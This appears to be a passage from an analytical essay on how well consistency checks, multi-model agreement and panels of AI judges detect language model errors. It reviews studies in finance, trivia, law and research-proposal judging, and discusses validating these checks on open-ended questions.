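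The filter is still useful. Discarding the inconsistent answers cuts the error rate by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%, while discarding the same number at random would leave it unchanged. However, the filter discards about two correct answers for every wrong one. If a person instead checks the inconsistent answers and corrects the wrong ones, no correct answers are lost and the overall error rate falls to 5.2%. That may be well worth the effort to reduce errors, but not to certify that the remaining answers are right.

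The share of errors that the filter misses also varies between sets of questions, as these figures calculated from the study's counts show:

| Questions | Error rate | Share of errors with high consistency |
|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 | 7.9% | 48% |
| CFA Level 2 | 8.9% | 58% |
| CMT | 9.1% | 60% |
| FinQA | 9.0% | 83% |

The models were about equally accurate on CMT and FinQA, but inconsistent errors made up 3.6% of the results on CMT and only 1.5% on FinQA. Someone who knew the missed share for one set and applied it to the other would get the error rate badly wrong. (All these percentages are less precise than 23,170 results would suggest, because they come from only 800 questions. A single question that both models always get wrong can add dozens of errors.)

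### Stricter thresholds and different rewordings

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1 only reduces the share of results that are both consistent and wrong from 5.24% to 5.05%. Zhang and colleagues take this small drop as evidence that repeated errors are a stable property of the models, but it follows partly from how they calculate the score. For multiple-choice questions, the score is 1 − H/log n, where H is the entropy of the n answers (a measure of how spread out they are). If three of four answers agree, the score is about 0.59, and the next possible score is 1, so any threshold between the two requires all four answers to agree. This is also why all the consistent errors with shuffled options had identical answers.

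A filter that already requires unanimity can become stricter only by asking more varied questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) gives an example with OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models from 2025. For each of 48 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, Ding sampled 50 answers with the options in their original order and 50 in each of two other orders. The smaller model, gpt-4.1-mini, kept the same majority answer in all three orders for only 35% of the questions, and gpt-4.1 did so for 56%. Some of the agreement within a single order therefore reflected an option's position rather than its content.

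*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) also found that changing the question works better than repeating it. On Mistral-7B, a small open model, its method had an F1 of 0.435, compared with 0.205 for a method based on repeated samples. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged, and a perfect method scores 1. So even the better method missed many wrong answers or flagged many correct ones.

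### Where consistency detects errors well

The best-known success is semantic entropy, described in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). They ask a model the same question ten times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the answers spread across the groups. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein mutation and sometimes a different one.

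Farquhar and colleagues report the results as an AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, while the best alternative reached 0.70. But they designed semantic entropy for arbitrary errors and say it does not help when a model is systematically wrong. For example, in *SAC3* (2023), ChatGPT consistently gave the wrong answer when asked whether pi is smaller than 3.2.

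In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy separately on self-consistent errors, where 15 further samples all meant the same as the model's first answer, and on other errors. Across four models and two sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on the other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. It can fall below chance because self-consistent errors show no variation, while some correct answers do.

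Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A violation rate would rank these models correctly but exaggerate how much the larger ones had improved.

The AUROC for all errors is a weighted average of its values for repeated and varied errors, so it depends on how often a model repeats its mistakes. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) asked two small models, LLaDA and Dream, each trivia question three times. Both failed about half the questions, but at least two of the three answers matched in 77% of LLaDA's failures and only 30% of Dream's. Disagreement between samples detected the repeated errors at about chance level for both models, and the varied errors with an AUROC of 0.96 for LLaDA and 0.88 for Dream. Over all errors, this gives an AUROC of 0.61 for LLaDA and about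 0.77 for Dream. The same check can therefore be much more useful on one model than on another with a similar error rate.

Darshan and colleagues point out that this split is partly circular, because agreement between answers both defines the two groups and serves as the test. When they kept the groups but measured variation in the wording or meaning of the full responses, the difference shrank but remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

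In other studies, the share of errors that a model repeats in every sample varies widely. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a small Llama model gave identical outputs in ten runs for about 12% of its errors on one dataset. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the share of errors where every sample had the same meaning ranged from 39% on ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. The model's probabilities for individual words still showed more uncertainty for wrong answers on six of the seven datasets, so users who can see those probabilities have another way to catch some repeated errors.

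If the share of repeated errors differs enough, ranking by consistency no longer matches ranking by accuracy. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the format of questions from two benchmarks. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model, answered 20% of TruthfulQA and 29% of the medical benchmark Med-HALT correctly. Its answers changed with the format on 23% of the TruthfulQA questions and 52% of the Med-HALT ones, so it was more consistent on TruthfulQA, where it was less accurate. Ding found a similar reversal between models. On GPQA, an average of 89% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed with its majority answer, compared with 82% for gpt-4.1-mini, but gpt-4.1's majority answer was right slightly less often (48% compared with 52%).

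### Adding a second model

Comparing two models catches a repeated error only if the second model does not make it too. In the finance study, both models were consistently wrong in 159 of the 4,264 cases they had in common. That is 3.5 times the 45 cases that Zhang and colleagues give as the number expected if the models' errors were independent. This ratio probably understates the overlap. The figure of 45 implies that each model was wrong about 10% of the time, which fits the rate of all errors better than the rate of consistent ones (about 5%). If so, 45 should be compared with all 282 cases where both models were wrong, which is 6.3 times as many.

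The 159 shared cases are 3.7% of the total, while 5.2% of all results in the study were consistent but wrong. If the common cases are typical, requiring both models to be consistent would remove less than a third of the consistent errors. Comparing the two models' answers could remove more, but on some questions both gave the same wrong answer every time.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes alone do not show which one.

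Tests on smaller models give better evidence for using a second model. Tan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. They also found that a detector trained on the internal activity of both the original model and a second one detected self-consistent errors better than one that used the original model alone. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) found that comparing answers with a second model's improved detection even when the second model was weaker.

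Some of the gain in Tan and colleagues' tests came from the second model's greater knowledge. In one comparison, the AUROC on self-consistent errors was 0.825 using the original model, 0.874 using a much larger one and 0.879 using both. The gain may also be smaller for today's strongest systems, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

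Pairing models from different families only slightly reduces how often both make the same error. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs of 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but both classifiers in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. About half of this overlap came from correlation. The rest was what two classifiers with those error rates would share by chance, and changing families did not reduce it.

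Gorbett and colleagues also measured how much of the overlap a negation check can expose. They paired each claim with one that must have the opposite answer and examined the models' own answers, after correcting for a tendency to say yes. Of the claims that two models both accepted on three datasets, 8% to 37% were false, but contradictions proved only 2% to 11% false. For many of the remaining false claims, both models had also rejected the true opposite, so there was no contradiction.

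### Panels of AI judges

Developers often ask several language models to judge the same answer and treat their agreement as evidence that the verdict is right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this with ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. The judges chose the better of two responses in 1,133 pairs with known preferences. Their average error correlation was 0.21, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

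10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

The average of the ten judges' errors is therefore about as variable as the average for 3.5 independent judges, though three or four of the ten would not necessarily vote as accurately as all of them. Ignoring the correlation can lead to false confidence. In up to 28% of comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent found one system significantly better, while a test that treated each pair of responses as one observation did not.

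Stronger judges made fewer errors, but their errors overlapped more. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. At those error rates, when one of them is wrong, each of the others has about a 60% chance of being wrong too. Adding weaker models to a panel of frontier judges made its errors more independent, but the resulting panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for these three.

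However, low correlation between votes does not guarantee reliability. Hossain and colleagues also reversed the reference labels on selected pairs, so that judges biased towards one position supported the wrong response. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable.

Judges with very different designs can also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% that independence would predict. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model of a similar class therefore improved accuracy by at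 most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, although it did save money. (The reference answers are human ratings, and some of the shared "errors" may come from raters applying different standards.)

Agreement among judges can still be good enough to rank models. *CoEval* (2026) used a panel of judges to rank 13 models, from GPT-4o down to a very small Llama model, without answer keys. A plain average of the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with true accuracy. Giving more weight to judges that agreed with the panel and to questions that separated the models raised the correlation to 0.95. The models' wide range of ability made them easier to rank.

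### How much a filter can save

How well a filter works depends heavily on the model. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took one statement about each of 93 contracts and asked four models twelve times whether the contract supported it, contradicted it or didn't mention it. They varied which other statements the model saw and which answers they requested. The table shows what would happen if a user kept only unanimous answers.

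| Model | Unanimous, out of 93 | Error rate, all answers | Error rate, unanimous | Share of wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 84 | 24.7% | 20.2% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 | 19.4% | 14.3% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 20.0% | 11.1% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 | 15.3% | 7.9% | 42% |

The filter nearly halves the error rate for Sonnet but cuts it by less than a fifth for Jev, the most consistent and least accurate of the four models. With only 93 contracts, small differences between models may be due to chance.

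Ding's results vary just as much. When gpt-4.1-mini reasoned step by step, keeping only the answers on which at least 80% of samples agreed reduced its error rate from 42% to 28%. For gpt-4.1, the same rule reduced the error rate only from 52% to 48%.

Agreement is more dependable as a signal to stop sampling. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once a model's answers agree. The rule needed 60% fewer samples on average and did not increase the error rate. It works even when the model is wrong, because agreement only has to indicate that more samples would not change the majority answer.

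## Carrying a validation over to open-ended questions

Open-ended questions, such as whether a suspect should get bail or which of two research proposals is better, have no procedure that settles which answer is right. Evaluators can count consistency violations on such questions but not errors, so they have to assume that the relation between violations and errors measured in chess, mathematics or forecasting still holds.

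### What has to stay the same

For the measured relation to hold in a new domain, five things must be about the same there:

- The error correlation has to match, because a violation rate of 1.9% is compatible with error rates from about 1% to 25% or more. It varies even between models that answer the same questions, as Darshan and colleagues found with trivia.
- The checks must remain sound. Every violation of the rotation rule in chess proves an error, but only around 60% of the violations that Cho and colleagues inspected in language tasks were genuine.
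- The questions must be similar in kind and difficulty. Leela's mistake rate without search rose about 200-fold from three-piece to five-piece endings, and the negation rule's correlation with forecasting accuracy was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on another.
- The systems must differ from one another about as much as before. The correlation of 0.62 among the 2024 forecasters would fall to about 0.37 if their violation rates varied half as much and the scatter around the trend stayed the same.
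- Nobody may have trained the systems on the checks. Training on majority answers can push agreement to 100% whether accuracy rises or falls.

None of these conditions holds reliably, even among domains with known answers. But ranking systems by error rate requires weaker conditions than estimating the rates themselves. For two yes/no questions with the same true answer, the violation rate rises with the error rate if the error rate is under 50% and the error correlation is fixed below 1. The ranking therefore stays correct even if the correlation differs from the one measured earlier, as long as every system compared has the same correlation.

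### Legal decisions and inexact rules

The rules in chess and probability follow from definitions, but in law someone has to judge whether a rule is true. Fluri and colleagues ran two tests in law that show how this need for judgment weakens a consistency check.

In the first, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using their age, sex, current charge and criminal record. The researchers made five milder and five more serious versions of each case, for example by adding prior crimes or changing a felony to a misdemeanour. A worse record should never lead to a more lenient decision. In 78 cases (5%), the decision moved in the wrong direction for at least one version. Ten of these were complete reversals between granting and denying bail, and the rest involved the answer "undecided". When the researchers raised the temperature, a setting for how random the model's output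 is, from 0 to 0.5, the count fell from 78 to 21.

Earlier studies with the same data asked whether the suspect would commit another crime within two years. That question has a factual answer, but the rule might not hold for it, since one more conviction could conceivably go with a lower risk of reoffending. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead, because they considered it clearly unfair to release someone only if their record is worse. This made the rule more reliable but removed the ground truth, because no one can look up whether a suspect deserved bail. Evaluators will often face the same choice with open-ended questions.

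The 5% is also weak evidence of the quality of the decisions. The same model's forecasts for an event and its negation added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 53% of pairs. Fluri and colleagues think the bail decisions were more consistent because each case had so few details that the model could apply a simple rule. A judge who applied a simple rule, such as denying bail to everyone with a prior conviction, would pass this check every time, whether or not the decisions were good.

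The second test used a classifier that read the facts of a case and predicted whether a state had breached the European Convention on Human Rights. GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrased one fact in each of 500 cases. When the researchers chose the fact at random, the verdict changed only if the classifier had been close to undecided. When they chose the fact the classifier weighted most heavily, the paraphrase reversed half of the "no breach" verdicts but only 7% of the "breach" verdicts.

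The court has ruled on these cases, so the classifier's verdicts can be compared with the court's. The classifier's accuracy, precision and recall on the full test set imply that its "no breach" verdicts were right about 82% of the time and its "breach" verdicts about 81%. The two groups were almost equally accurate, yet their violation rates differed by a factor of seven, so using violations to decide which verdicts to trust would have been misleading.

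Some of the reversals may not be errors. The researchers checked the paraphrases by hand but concede that they may have missed some that describe a different event. In one of their examples, a "village" becomes a "town". That probably wouldn't matter in court, but other small changes could. If some paraphrases change the correct verdict, the check is unsound and can penalise the better system. For example, if 5% of them did, a perfect judge would have a violation rate of 5%, while a careless one who overlooked every change could have a rate of zero.

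Fluri and colleagues raise a further problem with predictions that influence what they predict. If depositors act on an AI system's forecasts, forecasting a 90% chance that a bank will fail might start a run that makes it fail, while forecasting a 5% chance might keep it safe. Both forecasts could be reasonable, so comparing the answers of two copies of the system, asked separately, would not be a sound check.

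### Whether checkable domains are representative

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues hypothesise that the link between consistency and accuracy extends to smarter forecasters and longer time horizons. They expect a system to have difficulty passing many different checks without a consistent picture of the world. This argument does not depend on when a question resolves. The rules also stay exact, because the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to one whether the event is due next month or in 2040. Of the five conditions, a longer horizon mainly threatens the one about difficulty.

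The case is weaker for stronger forecasters, since they may resemble one another more and make different errors from weaker ones. Paleka and colleagues warn that the forecasters they tested may not represent future ones. They also cite a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between consistency under paraphrasing and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception will probably repeat it however the question is worded.

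More generally, checkable domains may be unrepresentative because developers can easily reward right answers during training when a program can grade them. Models may therefore be unusually good in exactly the domains where researchers can validate a check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. When they tested whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 98% of 50 unpublished, research-level physics problems, according to results quoted in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026).

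But AI systems do well at some tasks that people call open-ended. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems and asked them to design experiments, which a separate coding agent then ran. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the best attempts by human experts by a margin equivalent to having 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

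These results suggest that the gap depends on how much of a task someone can score. Sherburn's models could choose any experiment, but each attempt ended in a numerical score, and there is no such score for choosing a good question.

The gap matters for consistency checks because training against correct answers probably changes which errors remain as well as how many. In mathematics, this training removes mistakes that a checker can catch, including those a model would otherwise repeat every time. Nothing comparable corrects repeated mistakes on questions of judgment, so errors may be more correlated there. If they are, the same violation rate would indicate more errors in research judgment than in mathematics. No one seems to have measured the correlation in both kinds of domain for the same models.

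### Consistency in judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closest to a validation on open-ended questions. It tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these preferences about 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and every other model's score was within the range expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way.

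Baig and colleagues also checked consistency. The order of two proposals should not affect which one is better, so they swapped the order and measured how far each model's stated probability moved. The average shift ranged from 4 percentage points for Fable 5 to 25 for Qwen3.7-Max. Across the 19 models, the correlation between this shift and accuracy was −0.46, so more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

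This is weak evidence that the relation carries over. Even if the 19 models were independent, a measured correlation of −0.46 would be compatible with anything from about −0.76 to −0.01, and several of the models come from the same developer. Leaving out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the lowest accuracy and the second-largest shift, weakens the correlation to about −0.28. More importantly, the models may hardly differ in accuracy. If all 19 were equally accurate, chance alone would give their scores on 92 pairs a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the actual standard deviation is also about 5.

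The order check also missed a mistake that most of the models shared. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answered the same research question, and the models saw each pair with and without that question. When the question was shown, 16 of the 19 models did worse than a coin flip on these pairs, and their average accuracy was 33%. Other researchers agreed with the labels on 82% of these pairs. The models' explanations suggest that they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points.

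Swapping the order of the proposals does not reveal this bias, because a model with the bias will choose the more responsive proposal in either position. An evaluator could detect it by comparing verdicts with and without the question, but would only think to do so if they already suspected it.

A LessWrong forum commenter on the *TASTE* post objects that neither the people nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. So the labels are quick expert judgments, and a model's answer could be right even when it differs from them.

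### Testing surrogates in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements used in place of the outcomes patients care about, usually because they are available sooner. For example, a trial might measure tumour growth instead of survival. A violation rate is similarly a surrogate for an error rate.

A correlation across patients is not enough to validate a surrogate. Heart-attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those heartbeats. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose main results appeared in 1991, 63 of 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

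Researchers therefore collect many randomised trials. For each one, they calculate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the final outcome, then examine how well the first effect predicts the second across trials. Sargent and colleagues did this for colon cancer in 2005 with 18 trials and more than 20,000 patients. They concluded that three-year survival without recurrence was a good surrogate for five-year overall survival. Such a result applies only to the same disease and similar treatments.

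For AI systems, the equivalent of a treatment is a change to the system, such as more search or a new training method. Most of the evidence on forecasters compares different systems, which is like comparing different patients. The few experiments that changed a system gave mixed results. More search reduced both violations and mistakes in chess, whereas correcting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for negation reduced negation violations but made the forecasts less accurate. Validating the violation rate as a surrogate would take many such experiments in many domains, each measuring the effect on both violations and accuracy.

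### Predicting a domain left out of the fit

A researcher with several checkable domains can test directly whether a relation carries over. The researcher fits the relation on all the domains except one, predicts the error rate in that domain from its violations, and compares the prediction with the true error rate. The researcher repeats this for each domain.

The finance study by Zhang and colleagues has enough data for a small example. Suppose reviewers grade only the answers that a consistency filter flags, but want to know the total error rate. They need a multiplier, which is the number of errors in all answers divided by the number in the flagged answers. The multiplier in the table for each set of questions is calculated from the other three sets.

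| Set left out | Errors among flagged answers, as a share of all answers | Multiplier from the other sets | Predicted error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 | 4.09% | 2.81 | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| CFA Level 2 | 3.70% | 2.56 | 9.5% | 8.9% |
| CMT | 3.64% | 2.53 | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| FinQA | 1.55% | 2.26 | 3.5% | 9.0% |

The method works well for two sets, overestimates the errors on CFA Level 1, and misses more than half of the errors on FinQA. FinQA is the only set that asks for free-form calculations instead of multiple-choice answers, so changing the format was enough to break the relation, even with the same two models and broad subject.

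The predictions also need to beat a simple guess, which they don't do here. Guessing each set's error rate from the overall rate of the other three, without using consistency, would have been off by 0.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for the predictions in the table. The guess does well because the four sets are about equally hard, so a fairer test would use domains with very different error rates.

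The test would also need many domains. If the predictions succeeded in all of ten domains chosen at random, we could be 95% confident only that they would fail in less than 26% of such domains. Even that bound would not apply to open-ended domains, because they are not a random sample of the checkable ones. Researchers could make the test more relevant by fitting the relation on the most exact domains, such as chess and mathematics, and then predicting results in less exact ones, first forecasting and then legal cases with known rulings. If the predictions get worse as the domains become less exact, there is little reason to trust them on open-ended questions.

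### Marking a small sample

An evaluator can avoid much of this extrapolation by asking experts to mark some answers in the new domain. Most of the marking should go to consistent answers, because they contain all the errors that a filter misses. But a small sample gives only a rough limit on the error rate. If experts mark 100 consistent answers and find no errors, the true error rate among them could still be about 3%.

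Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting three figures from a sample like this: the error rate among the answers the filter keeps, the share of all errors it keeps, and how often a consistent error is identical in every version of the question. They leave open whether their results hold in law, medicine or engineering.

If another model marked the sample, the marks would be least reliable on the questions where the evaluator most needs them. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Krumdick and colleagues, who found that, on business and finance questions, AI judges without a reference answer agreed with experts mainly when the judges could answer the question correctly themselves.

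Expert labels contain errors too, and the evaluator can correct for them under some assumptions. If two equally reliable experts make independent mistakes and agree 77% of the time on which of two proposals is better, each is right about 87% of the time. A model that agrees with such an expert on 60% of pairs is right on about 64%, if its mistakes are unrelated to the expert's. The correction fails if experts share a mistaken view, because their agreement then makes the labels look more reliable than they are.

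Better procedures help researchers agree. In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons before discussing them, little better than chance. Among the preferences they held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68%. Averaging two researchers' original scores did not have the same effect, so the conversations seem to have added information. The researchers discovered, for example, that 17% of their disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems or research techniques would behave, and marking more answers will not resolve those.

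### Planting errors

The remaining option is to create the errors, as software testers do. A researcher takes work that experts consider sound, inserts a flaw, asks the system to judge the flawed work in several related ways, and counts how many of the wrong verdicts come with a consistency violation.

Planted errors can also give an estimate of how many natural ones remain. Suppose a researcher plants 50 flaws in a set of research proposals, and a check exposes 40 of them along with 20 natural flaws. If natural flaws are as easy to expose as planted ones, there were about 25 in total and 5 remain. If they are only half as easy to expose, there were about 50 and 30 remain. The estimate therefore depends on how well the planted flaws imitate natural ones. Liaqat and colleagues' checks exposed 71% of the faults planted in a chess program, but those faults concerned illegal moves, so the rate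 may not apply to errors of judgment.

Inserting a flaw into a proposal tests whether the system notices problems, but it does not reproduce the shared errors that consistency checks are most likely to miss. A researcher could imitate those errors by training a copy of the model to believe something false, such as that a useless research method works well, and then running the checks on questions where the belief matters. The belief would probably affect most wordings of a question, much as a natural misconception does. If the checks exposed few of these beliefs, that would give the evaluator a direct reason to distrust a low violation rate in that domain. Even if the checks exposed most of them, natural misconceptions could be harder to find, because a model may hold beliefs from its original training more consistently than beliefs it learned in brief extra training.
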